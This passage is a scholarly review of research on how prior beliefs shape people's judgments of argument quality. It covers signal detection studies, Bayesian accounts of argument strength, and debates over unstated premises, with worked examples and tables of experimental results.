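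The same result in three experiments is good evidence that belief changes response bias here, but weaker evidence that belief does not affect discrimination. Each student's $d'$ for one side of a topic was based on only five relevant and five irrelevant reasons, so it was a rough measure, and the experiments could easily have missed a small effect.

Earlier work gave a more hopeful picture of good reasoners. In 1997, Stanovich and West introduced the Argument Evaluation Test, in which people read a claim, an argument for it, a counterargument and a rebuttal, and then rate the quality of the rebuttal. Experts rate the same rebuttals. The researchers then estimate how closely each participant's ratings follow the experts' ratings and how closely they follow the participant's own beliefs.

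Wolfe and Kurby reported both influences, and found that people whose ratings followed the experts' judgments more closely were less influenced by their own beliefs. Some of that relationship may come from the scoring, because the more variation in a person's ratings the experts' judgments explain, the less is left for the person's beliefs to explain. Discrimination ($d'$) and response bias ($C$) don't have this trade-off, so a judge can discriminate well and still have a large belief-driven response bias.

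### Belief against quality in longer arguments

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann wanted to study arguments more like those on social media. They report three experiments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (*Cognition*, 2025). Participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, for instance that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim.

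According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), the researchers' good arguments contained statistical or causal evidence, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States and other rich countries. The bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people, mostly Democrats, confirmed that the good arguments looked better when placed beside the bad ones.

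In Experiment 1, participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but their own beliefs affected the ratings two and a half to three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. Stating their beliefs first might have led them to think that those beliefs were supposed to count. So in Experiment 2, half the participants rated the arguments first, and the results did not change.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) replicated the belief effect with 152 American participants. Every argument was 75 words long. Some were good, and some relied on an authority's endorsement, for example by pointing out that Joe Biden, then president, supported abortion rights. Others were inconsistent, giving evidence for the conclusion, then against it, then more for it. Participants rated their beliefs on a seven-point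 scale and the arguments on a six-point scale.

People rated an argument about a third of a point higher for each step their belief moved towards its conclusion. Deans-Browne and colleagues multiplied this by six to get the difference in ratings between people at opposite ends of the belief scale, then compared it with the difference in ratings between good and authority-based arguments. The table also shows the rating differences for two smaller gaps in belief, calculated from the same increase per step.

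| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Good against authority-based arguments | 1.45 |
| Good against inconsistent arguments | 0.79 |
| Inconsistent against authority-based arguments | 0.66 |
| Strongest belief against strongest disbelief (6 steps) | 1.95 |
| Fairly strong belief against fairly strong disbelief (4 steps) | 1.30 |
| Mild belief against mild disbelief (2 steps) | 0.65 |

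Belief has a larger effect than argument quality only if one compares people far apart on the belief scale. The difference between a mild believer and a mild disbeliever has a smaller effect than the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one.

The size of the quality effect depends just as much on how bad the researchers chose to make the bad arguments. Quality would probably have made a bigger difference if those arguments had given completely irrelevant reasons, and a smaller one if they had been only slightly weaker than the good ones. The ratio of the belief effect to the quality effect has varied with the materials, from two and a half or three in Experiment 1 to about 1.3 in the 2024 study. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) also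 found a larger effect of belief than of quality, 1.2 points against 0.68. So belief can matter more than a noticeable difference in quality, but there is no general answer to how much more.

A comparison in the third *Cognition* experiment avoids this difficulty. According to Hedrih, the inconsistent arguments for the left-leaning and right-leaning positions on each topic contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own leaning. The evidence was nearly identical, so its quality can hardly explain why the two groups disagreed.

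FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2024 study as a successful replication. The replication was not independent, because Deans-Browne and Singmann worked on both papers. The 2024 study has the same design as the third experiment in their *Cognition* paper.

Even the good arguments in these experiments have gaps. One argument for legal abortion says that the *Roe v. Wade* ruling balanced a woman's right to bodily autonomy against the unborn child's right to life. It concludes that abortion can be consistent with both rights and so should be legal. The missing premise is that the law ought to permit whatever is consistent with both rights. A supporter of legal abortion may supply this premise without hesitation, while an opponent may not. Their ratings would then differ partly because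 they were assessing different arguments, but the experiments recorded only the ratings.

In the 2024 study, belief raised the ratings of good, inconsistent and authority-based arguments by similar amounts, which seems to agree with Wolfe and Kurby's finding that belief does not affect discrimination. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, however, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) divided ratings from such a task into two categories, applied signal detection theory, and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The researchers suspect that the results differ because of the statistical models, as signal detection theory does not treat equal differences in ratings as equal differences in perceived strength. The effect of belief on discrimination in everyday arguments is therefore less certain than its effect on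 ratings.

### Do people examine disliked arguments more closely?

One explanation for myside bias is that people accept arguments that fit their beliefs without much scrutiny and search the others for flaws. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, reported two experiments in support of this idea. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them to be weaker. As Seremeta and colleagues describe it, Taber and Lodge's 2006 study of political reasoning found that people tended to accept arguments that affirmed their position and reject those that offered evidence against it.

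The explanation resembles the selective scrutiny account of syllogisms and similarly predicts that if people check opposing arguments more carefully, they should be better at telling good ones from bad. Wolfe and Kurby found no such advantage in any of their experiments. But extra time need not improve accuracy. Someone who has already decided to reject an argument may spend the time building a case against it, and can do this as easily with a good argument as with a bad one.

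Wolfe and Kurby also review evidence that people do not always process opposing arguments differently from arguments they agree with. In two experiments with longer, one-sided texts, whether readers agreed with a text rarely predicted how long they took to read it or how much they remembered. In another experiment, people's opinions did not predict which sources they chose or which arguments they wrote when researching and writing an argumentative essay. Agreement with a claim did not improve memory for arguments either.

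Seremeta and colleagues tested memory for arguments in which one speaker distorts another's position to attack it. They too found no significant effect of ideology on how accurately or quickly people remembered the original position. However, they had only 20 participants, all left-wing, so they could have missed an effect.

Wolfe and Kurby nevertheless explain their results by differences in scrutiny, by which they mean that people demand a more relevant reason before they accept an unwelcome claim. People could apply this stricter threshold without any additional checking. Wolfe and Kurby did not measure how people processed the arguments, so their data cannot show whether they did more checking.

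*On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024) offers more direct evidence about timing. The researchers tracked the mouse movements of 249 British participants as they classified 48 arguments as strong or weak. The topics were the death penalty, climate policy and compensation for victims of online fraud. Participants made more mistakes when an argument's strength conflicted with their opinion of its conclusion. On these arguments, right and wrong answers took almost the same time, and the mouse movements showed similar hesitation. If overcoming myside bias required slow, deliberate correction, the right answers should have taken longer.

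But this result does not exclude disconfirmation bias. Some wrong answers called a weak argument for one's own side strong, and others called a strong argument for the other side weak. Disconfirmation bias predicts that people make the mistake about their own side quickly and the mistake about the other side slowly. An average over both mistakes could hide this difference.

Both sides accept that people rate opposing arguments lower, but they disagree about why. The cause matters for attempts to reduce the bias. Asking people to take more time might help if they accept arguments they agree with without reading them properly. It would help less if they read opposing and agreeable arguments with equal care but hold one set to a stricter standard.

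### Are the same people biased everywhere?

According to Wolfe and Kurby, Thompson and Evans (2012) found that how much belief bias people showed on formal arguments did not predict how much they showed on informal ones. This suggests that belief bias is not a stable trait, and that a short test with syllogisms would not identify people who will judge political arguments unfairly.

One reason may be that opinions about abortion or spanking are often deeply held, unlike the beliefs in most syllogism experiments. The tasks also involve different judgments. Someone might understand what logical necessity requires and still have a partisan sense of what counts as a good reason.

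A weak correlation can also come from imprecise measurement. A bias score is usually the difference between two sets of answers, and chance affects both. If two bias tests each have a reliability of 0.3, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores, the expected correlation between their scores is only 0.3 even if the underlying biases are identical. Thompson and Evans's result is a good reason not to use syllogism scores to measure political bias, but it doesn't show that the two biases are unrelated.

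Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, looked for consistency across political topics. They used factual claims instead of arguments, and asked 446 German adults, then another 1,359, to judge whether claims about climate and energy, or about migration and security, were true or false. For example, the claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year is false, and Stolp and colleagues count "false" as an answer that suits the right.

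Their measure, $b'$, compares accuracy on claims where the correct answer favors the political right with accuracy on claims where it favors the left. It converts both accuracy rates to positions on the normal curve, as the formula for $d'$ does, and subtracts the second from the first. Someone who gets 80% of the first kind and 50% of the second kind correct has a $b'$ of 0.84. A person who calls claims true when they help the right and false when they help the left will have a high $b'$. Wolfe and Kurby's students similarly accepted reasons for claims they believed. A general readiness to call claims true would instead show up in the response-bias measure $C$.

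People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration, with a correlation of 0.35 in both samples. Political knowledge and education were only weakly and inconsistently related to the strength of the bias. This fits Wolfe and Kurby's finding that better reasoners were no less biased. Stolp and colleagues also found little connection between bias and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, but that result is weaker evidence because their measure of this ability had a reliability of 0.23, compared with 0.65 for $b'$.

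Party identification and political values together accounted for nearly half of the variation in $b'$. Part of that connection arises because Stolp and colleagues kept only claims on which political orientation predicted accuracy in the expected direction. An uneven score may also reflect differences in knowledge rather than biased judgment, since people on the left and right may read different news and so know different facts. Such differences are less likely to affect how people judge an argument that contains all the information they need, which is one advantage of Gampa's experiments over a test of factual claims.

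### What the samples, topics and scales limit

Many of the participants were volunteers on research websites, paid online workers or students at a single American university. Gampa's Study 3 is the main exception, and it found a smaller effect than the two studies with website visitors. The difference may come from the samples, but Study 3 also excluded moderates and gave everyone non-political arguments first, so the comparison with Study 2 is not exact.

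The experiments also cover few topics. Wolfe and Kurby used two, and each participant in Gampa's later studies judged only four political arguments. In those studies, arguments about capital punishment received much lower ratings than arguments on the other topics, regardless of the judge's ideology, so the choice of topic can affect ratings more than the bias being studied.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe that abortion is wrong, and supporters and opponents differ in many other ways, including what they know and whom they trust. Wolfe and Kurby partly dealt with this by having everyone judge arguments on both sides. Believers did not accept more arguments against their own view than disbelievers did, so they were not simply more lenient. This leaves open whether the bias comes from the belief itself or from something that usually accompanies it, such as familiarity with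 one side's arguments. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the next step is to change people's beliefs directly and see whether their ratings change too.

What counts as a mistake depends on the response scale. Gampa and colleagues told participants to assume that the premises were true, so rejecting a valid argument because of a doubtful premise was an error. Participants who rate an argument's "quality" get no such instruction. They may give a low rating because they doubt the evidence or know a strong counterargument, and some theorists hold that prior beliefs should influence such a rating. The clearest evidence that belief leads people into error therefore comes from Gampa and colleagues' formal arguments, where the effects were modest. The effects on quality ratings are large, but they can't establish how much of the disagreement about an argument is error.

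## When relying on belief and filling gaps is reasonable

Outside a logic test, people usually read arguments to find out what to believe, and they would be foolish to ignore everything else they know. Bayesian theories of argument defend judges who rely on belief for this reason. They treat an argument as evidence that should raise or lower a reader's confidence in its conclusion.

### Arguments as evidence

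Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, applied the Bayesian approach to three kinds of argument that textbooks list as fallacies: arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. They proposed that arguments of the same form can be strong or weak depending on their content. They also tested in experiments whether people's judgments of strength depend on the factors that should matter under the theory, and concluded that Bayesian accounts of reasoning can be extended to everyday argument.

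*Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* (Hahn, 2020) compares two arguments from ignorance. One holds that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't, and the other that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. Neither is valid, but people reasonably take medicines because of arguments like the second. The strength of such an argument depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false, which Hahn calls the evidence's diagnosticity. If nobody has run any trials, there will be no reported side effects whether or not the drug is safe, so the lack of reports is not evidence that it is safe.

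Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. If $H$ is the conclusion and $E$ is the evidence,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the odds a reader gave the conclusion before seeing the evidence, and the fraction before it is the diagnosticity. Suppose a trial never finds serious side effects in a safe drug and misses them half the time in a dangerous one. A clean trial is then twice as likely if the drug is safe than if it is dangerous, so it doubles the odds that the drug is safe. Ten independent clean trials would multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

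Suppose two readers learn of a single clean trial. One was already 80% confident that the drug is safe, and the other only 20%.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence before | 80% | 20% |
| Odds before | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds after | 8 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Confidence after | 89% | 33% |

The trial gave both readers the same support, since it doubled the odds for each of them. They should therefore give the same answer when asked how strongly the trial supports the conclusion that the drug is safe. They should still give different answers when asked how convinced they are that the drug is safe, because a grade of conviction, unlike a grade of support, should take their earlier confidence into account.

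Asking how much the argument changed their minds would not measure support either. The sceptic moved by 13 percentage points and the believer by 9, and someone who started at 99% would have moved by only half a point. Hahn therefore uses the size of the change to compare arguments only when the starting confidence is the same. Other comparisons need a measure that doesn't depend on starting confidence, such as the factor of two in this example.

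Confusing the two grades can mislead other people. If the believer calls the trial strong partly because she already trusts the drug, and the sceptic treats her rating as information about the trial, he ends up counting her prior opinion as evidence.

Readers can also disagree about how strongly evidence supports a conclusion without being biased. Someone who suspects the manufacturer of hiding bad results will expect to see clean published trials even if the drug is dangerous, so for that reader a clean trial is weak evidence of safety. This suspicion is about how the evidence was produced, not whether the drug is safe, but people who distrust the company will often doubt the drug too. A similar mixture of beliefs could explain some of the effects of belief on quality ratings for political arguments.

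The Bayesian defence does not extend to the syllogism experiments, in which participants were asked to judge validity. As Hahn notes, the strength of a logically valid argument does not vary with its subject matter, so participants' beliefs about cigarettes were irrelevant. The defence also gives no special authority to majority opinion. Persuasion researchers often choose their "strong" arguments by having a group rate them beforehand, and Hahn objects that this only shows what the group found convincing.

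### Judging a source by what it claims

Readers often can't check the evidence for a claim, so they have to decide how far to trust its source. In experiments with simple messages, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that participants revised their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. The source's apparent reliability also affected how much the message influenced them.

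Collins and colleagues describe a model, developed by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which it is rational to trust a source less when it says something implausible, even though this may look like a way to dismiss unwelcome news. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random. Someone who announces that the Earth is flat is therefore probably unreliable, because a reliable source would not have said it.

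Suppose the believer and the sceptic both think a commentator has a 1/3 chance of being reliable, and he announces that the drug is safe. If it is safe, the probability that he would say so is 2/3 (the 1/3 chance that he is reliable, plus half of the remaining 2/3). If it is dangerous, the probability is 1/3. His announcement therefore doubles the odds that the drug is safe, and the two readers again end up at 89% and 33%.

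But they now disagree about how reliable the commentator is. The believer's confidence in his reliability has risen from 33% to 44%, and the sceptic's has fallen to 17%. Neither has reasoned badly, yet when he makes another claim on an unrelated subject, the believer should multiply the odds that it is true by 2.6 and the sceptic by only 1.4.

Prior belief can therefore legitimately affect a judgment of support by changing how much a reader trusts the source. It can also increase disagreement, since each side will discount sources the other has learned to trust. Collins and colleagues discuss the effect they found as a possible contributor to polarization.

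In the policy argument, most readers can't check the forecast that A would prevent more deaths, so the writer's reliability matters there. It doesn't matter to the step from that forecast to what the government ought to do, because readers can examine that step themselves, and even a trustworthy writer can leave a gap in it.

### Which premises may a reader supply?

Conversation would be impossible if people had to state every premise. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison of the things people take for granted in an inquiry to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn. Besides leaving such things unquestioned, readers who follow the principle of charity prefer a sensible missing premise to a silly one.

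Which premise counts as missing depends on why the reader wants it. *Unstated Premises* (Burke, 1985) explains Robert Ennis's distinction between used and needed assumptions. A used assumption is one the arguer relied on, consciously or not. Readers identify it by looking for the best explanation of what the arguer said, given what is known about that person and the situation. A needed assumption is one that would make the argument good, whatever the arguer had in mind. If a doctor wrote the policy argument because she thinks saving lives comes before everything else, that conviction is her used assumption, but someone could defend the same recommendation with a much weaker principle.

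Sometimes the arguer had nothing in mind for a charitable reader to recover. According to *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994), a used assumption is often just a failure to consider some possibility. A person boiling an egg assumes that the stove will not turn into a wombat, but has never thought about it. The writer of the policy argument may never have thought about what policy A would do to people's freedom.

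The phrase "needed assumption" can also mislead, because many different premises could usually fill a gap. Stephen Norris and Ennis argued that no particular unstated assumption is logically necessary to an argument. *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) defends the opposite view. The American law school admission test relies on that opposite view in questions where people must identify an assumption that an argument requires.

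Govier warns that readers who are free to choose a premise can rescue almost any argument. Readers who add premises generously will find few fallacies, or none if they insist on making every argument valid. She thinks people are tempted to do this because they confuse a good reconstruction with an accurate one. A clear and logical version of an argument may be inaccurate, just as a beautiful portrait may not resemble the sitter. Some people do reason badly, and a reader who is too charitable will never notice when they do.

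Govier adds that extreme charity makes the stated premises pointless. A reader who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true can collect the best evidence from anywhere, but a judge of the argument has to assess how much the stated premises support the conclusion.

### Three ways to complete the policy argument

Govier illustrates the choice with an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin thought that sterilizing a woman after her twentieth child would shock nobody, and concluded that the limit could be lowered until the population was under control. A reader could fill the gap with a premise about this case alone, a principle about medical operations, or a principle about everything that is permissible in extreme cases. A broad principle gives critics something new to examine, but it may be unfair to Hardin, who never asserted it.

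The policy argument has the same problem. The bridging premise that repaired it earlier, that a government ought to adopt whichever of two policies would prevent more deaths, is a universal principle. The arguer must therefore accept that a government should confine the whole population for two years if that saved one more life than the alternative, and ban private cars if the only other option was a speed limit that saved fewer people. Anyone who thinks that freedom, fairness or cost can outweigh a small difference in deaths will reject the principle, as will anyone who would rather save a few children than a slightly larger number of people who are close to death anyway.

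A more cautious arguer might say that other things must be equal:

> When a government must choose between two policies that are equal in every other important respect, it ought to adopt the one that would prevent more deaths.

This principle is true and hardly anyone would reject it, but a charitable reader who supplies only the principle has not made the argument valid. The argument also needs the premise that A and B are equal in every other important respect, and anyone who knows about the confinement will deny that.

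The least demanding way to make the argument valid is to add a bare conditional, a sentence that simply joins the stated premise to the conclusion:

> If policy A would prevent more deaths than policy B, the government ought to adopt A.

This does not commit the arguer to any claim about cars or any other pair of policies. But people who doubted the original argument will doubt the conditional for the same reasons. Govier does not count it as a missing premise because assessing it is no easier than assessing the argument without it.

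Burke shows that charity tends to lead to the bare conditional, which says only that if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true. Ennis had recommended attributing the most plausible premise that would fill the gap, because it is unfair to burden an argument with a less plausible one. But every premise that makes the argument valid implies the bare conditional, so a reader who realizes this can't consistently find any of them more plausible than the conditional. A rule in W. W. Norton's *Implicit Premises*, that the added premise should not commit us to more than is necessary, also favors the conditional. The most charitable reading thus adds nothing that helps anyone evaluate the argument.

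Adding the bare conditional also lets belief in the conclusion influence the judgment again. Logicians often interpret "if P, then C" to mean that either P is false or C is true. On this interpretation, anyone who already thinks the government ought to adopt A must accept the conditional, even if their reason is that A is cheaper. They could then declare the policy argument valid with a true added premise, merely because they agree with its conclusion. Hitchcock observes that defending the conditional in this way begs the question.

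Burke suggests a fair verdict for cases in which a broad principle fails but a narrower one might survive. The critic should say that the argument depends on an unstated claim that there is no apparent reason to accept, rather than that it rests on a false principle. The confinement example refutes the universal principle without showing that policy A is wrong, so the arguer still needs to explain why the number of deaths should settle this choice.

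### Arguments with no missing premise

Hitchcock doubts that most arguments said to have missing premises really do, because he has a broader idea of when a conclusion follows. Tomorrow is Tuesday follows from "Today is Monday", for example, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that "If today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" is the principle by which people draw that conclusion, not a further premise. Formal consequence depends only on logical words such as "all" and "not", while material consequence also depends on what the other words mean or on facts about the subject. Hitchcock thinks the conclusions of most of these arguments are meant to follow materially, so no premise is missing.

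A Lewis Carroll story, which Govier retells, shows that readers must sometimes use a principle without writing it down. A tortoise accepts that A and B are true, and that if they are true then Z is true, but refuses to conclude Z until the step from these claims to Z is added as a premise. Once Achilles adds it, the longer argument has a new step that needs its own premise, and so on forever.

Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, reaches a similar view by asking what an arguer is committed to. Someone who says "The stone was an emerald, so it was green" makes three claims: that it was an emerald, that it was green, and that if it was an emerald, then it was green. The generalization that all emeralds are green supports the third claim, much as a jeweller's report might support the first. Speakers usually offer such support only when challenged, and Grennan regards the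 argument as complete without it.

A judge who accepts this still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. Hitchcock replaces the argument's recurring terms with variables, then looks for cases where the resulting rule fails. For example, some people argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. If the rule covered every activity, one could object that riding without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang gliding, which is legal, yet the law should still require seat belts. That objection seems unfair, so Hitchcock limits the rule to recreational drugs, which are clearly what the argument is about.

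The rule must hold in imagined cases as well as actual ones, and not for a trivial reason, such as the conclusion being acceptable whatever the premises were. This last requirement prevents a supporter of policy A from approving the argument just because they already think A is right.

For the policy argument, the rule would be that if one of two policies would prevent more deaths, the government ought to adopt it. A policy that prevented more deaths by confining people for two years would be a counterexample, even if the real policy A confines nobody. But if the surrounding discussion has established that both policies cost the same and restrict people equally, a judge may limit the rule to such policies, and the conclusion then follows. Hitchcock's objection therefore defends many ordinary arguments against a pedantic judge, but it applies to the policy argument only if the context supplies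 this missing information.

### Making the reader do the work

Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, argue that a speaker who leaves a premise unstated treats it as something everyone already accepts, which shifts the burden of proof to the hearer. A hearer who objects must work out what the premise is, state it, and show that it is unacceptable. They may look ignorant or disloyal for questioning what "we all know". If nobody objects, the discussion continues as if everyone had agreed.

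In one of their examples, the Obama administration wrote to Congress in June 2011 to justify its military operations in Libya. It argued that the operations were not "hostilities" because they did not involve American ground troops. The unstated premise was that there are no hostilities without ground troops, but air strikes might count too. The War Powers Resolution, the law at issue, did not define the word, so members of Congress who rejected the premise would have had trouble proving it wrong.

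Macagno and Damele add that an unstated premise can be effective even if it only resembles one the audience accepts. This may be the greatest danger in the policy argument. Readers might approve of it while thinking of a principle that holds when other things are equal, which hardly anyone disputes, although the argument needs the much stronger universal principle. If the writer had stated the universal principle, readers would have had a definite claim to test against cases such as the two years of confinement.

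An unstated premise that persuades one audience may fail with another. Macagno and Damele discuss O.J. Simpson's murder trial, in which the defence attacked a detective who had falsely denied using racist language. The unstated premise was that the jury should not believe such a man. They report that the argument was very effective with a mostly Black jury, but that the same evidence had much less effect on a mostly white jury in a later civil trial. The civil trial also had a lower standard of proof, so the comparison does not show how much the premise mattered.

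These are analyses of individual cases, not experiments. They explain how an omission could help to persuade people, but not why an argument is bad. Hahn argues that theories which blame fallacies on an unfair shift in the burden of proof reverse cause and effect, because the shift is unfair only if the argument was already poor. An argument that omits the order of the days of the week also leaves the hearer to raise any objection, and nobody minds.

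### A test for graders

A grader has to supply some premises, or she would punish sensible answers for leaving out trivial facts. But she may, without noticing, supply them only for conclusions she likes. A general reminder to look for assumptions may not help much. In an informal experiment by Delin and colleagues, two groups of 15 people tried to join nine dots with four straight lines, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square of dots. After a minute, the researchers told one group that they were making a false assumption. The two groups took almost the same time on average. A second experiment with seven puzzles also showed no benefit from a warning. The experiments used puzzles rather than arguments, but they suggest that graders need something more specific to do.

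One possibility is to consider an argument for the other side with a similar gap:

> Policy B would confine fewer people than policy A, so the government ought to adopt B.

If a supporter of A was willing to supply the principle that governments ought to prevent more deaths, she should also be willing to supply the principle that governments ought to confine fewer people. Both arguments then become valid. Since the government can't adopt both policies, at least one of the principles must be false if the forecasts are right. If she instead qualifies both principles with "other things being equal", neither argument is valid as it stands. She should not complete the argument for A with a mild principle and the argument for B with a sweeping one.

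Charity is harmless when the grader applies it equally to both sides and records the premises she adds, so that anyone who uses her grade can reject an added premise and judge the argument without it. If she doesn't record them, both arguments get credit for premises they do not contain. Recording them is still not enough if she adds premises only for the side she favours, although it at least lets other people see the help she gave.

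## Studies of what readers supply when a premise is missing

A grader can be too generous to her own side in this way only if she supplies missing premises. To test whether people do this, researchers can show some readers an argument with its bridging premise and others the same argument without it. If readers normally fill the gap themselves, stating the premise should make little difference to their verdicts.

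### Arguments with and without their bridging premise

*Processing Syllogisms And Enthymemes In Relation To Their Logical And Pragmatic Function* (2002), a paper from a conference on argumentation, reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 96 participants each rated eight arguments on disputed topics such as abortion, casino gambling and capital punishment. One of them, slightly reworded, was:

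> The law should require whatever helps to reduce violent crime.
>
> Registering handguns can help to reduce violent crime.
>
> So the law should require people to register handguns.

Half the participants saw all three sentences. The other half saw only the last two, which move from what registration does to what the law should require, much as the policy argument moves from deaths to what the government should do. The researchers also wrote a weak version, in which the reason for registration is that it tells the government where most hunters live, and the bridging premise is that the law should require giving the government this information.

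Within each group, half the participants rated each argument's "logical soundness" from 1 to 6, and the others rated how persuasive it was. By logical soundness the researchers mean validity. The average ratings were:

| | Without the bridging premise | With the bridging premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical soundness | 3.28 | 3.60 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.42 |

Among participants who rated soundness, the average ratings of complete and shortened arguments differed by only a third of a point. A strict judge of validity would have given every complete argument a 6 and every shortened one a 1. The quality of the reason made five times as much difference. Strong arguments averaged 4.24 and weak ones 2.64, although both had the same logical form. Few of these participants had studied logic, and many seem to have judged how good the reason was.

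The researchers found no sign that readers supplied the missing premise. Complete arguments received relatively many 6s for soundness. Shortened arguments received more 1s than complete ones, and the rest of their ratings were spread almost evenly from 2 to 6. If readers had restored the premise, the two sets of ratings should have been similar. This is some evidence against automatic gap-filling, but the test was weak because even readers who were shown the premise made little use of it.

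In the second experiment, 96 participants rated the strength of arguments from 1 to 10. Again, half of them saw the arguments without a bridging premise. The others saw three-sentence arguments, but in half of these the extra premise did not connect the reason to the conclusion.

| Average strength | No extra premise | Bridging premise | Unconnected premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong arguments | 6.44 | 7.82 | 5.68 |
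| Weak arguments | 4.01 | 6.52 | 4.30 |
| All arguments | 5.22 | 7.17 | 4.98 |

The paper gives the first column and the 7.82, and the other figures can be calculated from its remaining averages. It also prints 6.75 and 5.41 as the averages for all arguments with a bridging premise and with an unconnected one, but those are its averages for strong and weak three-sentence arguments, apparently repeated by mistake. On the printed figures, even an unconnected premise makes an argument look stronger, a result the researchers call surprising. On the corrected figures, an unconnected premise makes the argument look slightly weaker, and a bridging premise raises its rating by about two points.

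Participants therefore responded to whether the extra premise filled the gap in the argument, and they had not already given the shortened argument full credit for it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers routinely supply a missing premise and then judge the argument as if it were complete.

Readers might still supply a missing premise when it seems obvious. The bridging premise added about 1.4 points to strong arguments and 2.5 to weak ones, perhaps because readers already assumed that the law should reduce violent crime, but not that the government should know where hunters live. However, an unconnected premise narrowed the difference between strong and weak arguments almost as much, from 2.4 points to 1.4, and gap-filling doesn't explain that.

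In both experiments, people on average gave higher ratings to arguments that included their bridging premise. This counts against a simple version of the conjecture about models, in which leaving out a premise usually wins more approval. But no participant had to choose between the short and complete versions of an argument, as a grader comparing two answers might.

### Filling a gap or overlooking it

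The researchers also mention an informal study in which they asked college students to judge whether arguments with a missing premise were sound. The students did not supply the premise on their own, and they usually couldn't provide one when asked. The researchers don't report how many students took part or which arguments they read.

This suggests that people might also approve of an incomplete argument because they overlook the gap. In the policy argument, such a reader never considers whether the death count settles the matter. She may approve because she likes policy A, or because saving lives sounds like the right sort of reason. A reader who fills the gap, by contrast, relies on some principle about preventing deaths and judges that the conclusion follows with its help.

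Both readers give the argument a good rating, but they may react differently if someone states the principle that a government ought to adopt whichever policy would prevent more deaths. If the first reader was relying on that principle, she will recognise it as one she already accepts. The second reader is considering it for the first time and may reject both the principle and the argument. If readers often overlook missing premises, a writer who omits a premise can win approval even from people who would reject it.

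The students' difficulty counts against the idea that readers consciously add a sentence and then check the longer argument. It doesn't prove that the students overlooked the gap. People follow many rules of grammar that they can't state, and they may rely on principles about law and government in the same way.

Some readers may also see that the conclusion does not follow and still rate the argument highly because they think the reason is good. A high rating alone cannot show whether a reader filled the gap, overlooked it, or noticed it and didn't mind.

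### Do people embellish arguments they like?

If agreement makes readers add something to an argument, they might later mistake the addition for part of the text. Deans-Browne, Roth and their colleagues tested this in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. They started from a theory that new information reactivates related information in memory. An argument that fits a reader's beliefs might then bring supporting facts to mind, which could make the argument seem better than it is.

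A reader who fills in missing premises from her own beliefs should later be more confident of having seen statements that fit those beliefs, whether or not she saw them. A 1992 meta-analysis found this pattern in memory for information that fits a stereotype.

The researchers recruited 125 Americans online and excluded 13 who failed attention checks, leaving 112. As in the group's earlier experiments, each participant rated their belief in eight political claims and then the quality of one argument for each. Four of the arguments were good and four were inconsistent, with evidence on both sides. Participants then took an unexpected memory test. For each argument, they saw ten statements and rated how confident they were that they had read each one, from 1 (definitely new) to 6 (definitely old).

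Six of the ten statements supported the argument's conclusion and four opposed it. The old statements came from the argument, and some of the new ones came from arguments on the same topic that the participant had not seen. Someone who had read the argument about *Roe v. Wade*, for instance, might have to decide whether it had included the statement that women who are denied abortions are more likely to have financial problems.

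As in earlier studies, quality ratings rose with belief, by 0.20 points for each step up the seven-point belief scale. (The paper prints 0.29 in one place, but only 0.20 matches its stated total of 1.2 points across the six steps.) The memory test also worked, since participants' confidence was 1.45 points higher for old statements than for new ones.

Whether a statement fitted the participant's beliefs had no significant overall effect on confidence. The estimated effect per step of belief was 0.00 points for good arguments and 0.04 points for inconsistent ones, where it amounted to 0.24 points between the extremes of the scale. This small effect applied to both old and new statements, so it resembles a response bias, in which people more readily say they have seen a statement that fits their beliefs, rather than better memory for such statements.

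Participants also found it harder to tell old statements from new ones when the argument was inconsistent. The researchers suggest that when a memory task is difficult, people answer the easier question of whether a statement is believable instead of whether they saw it.

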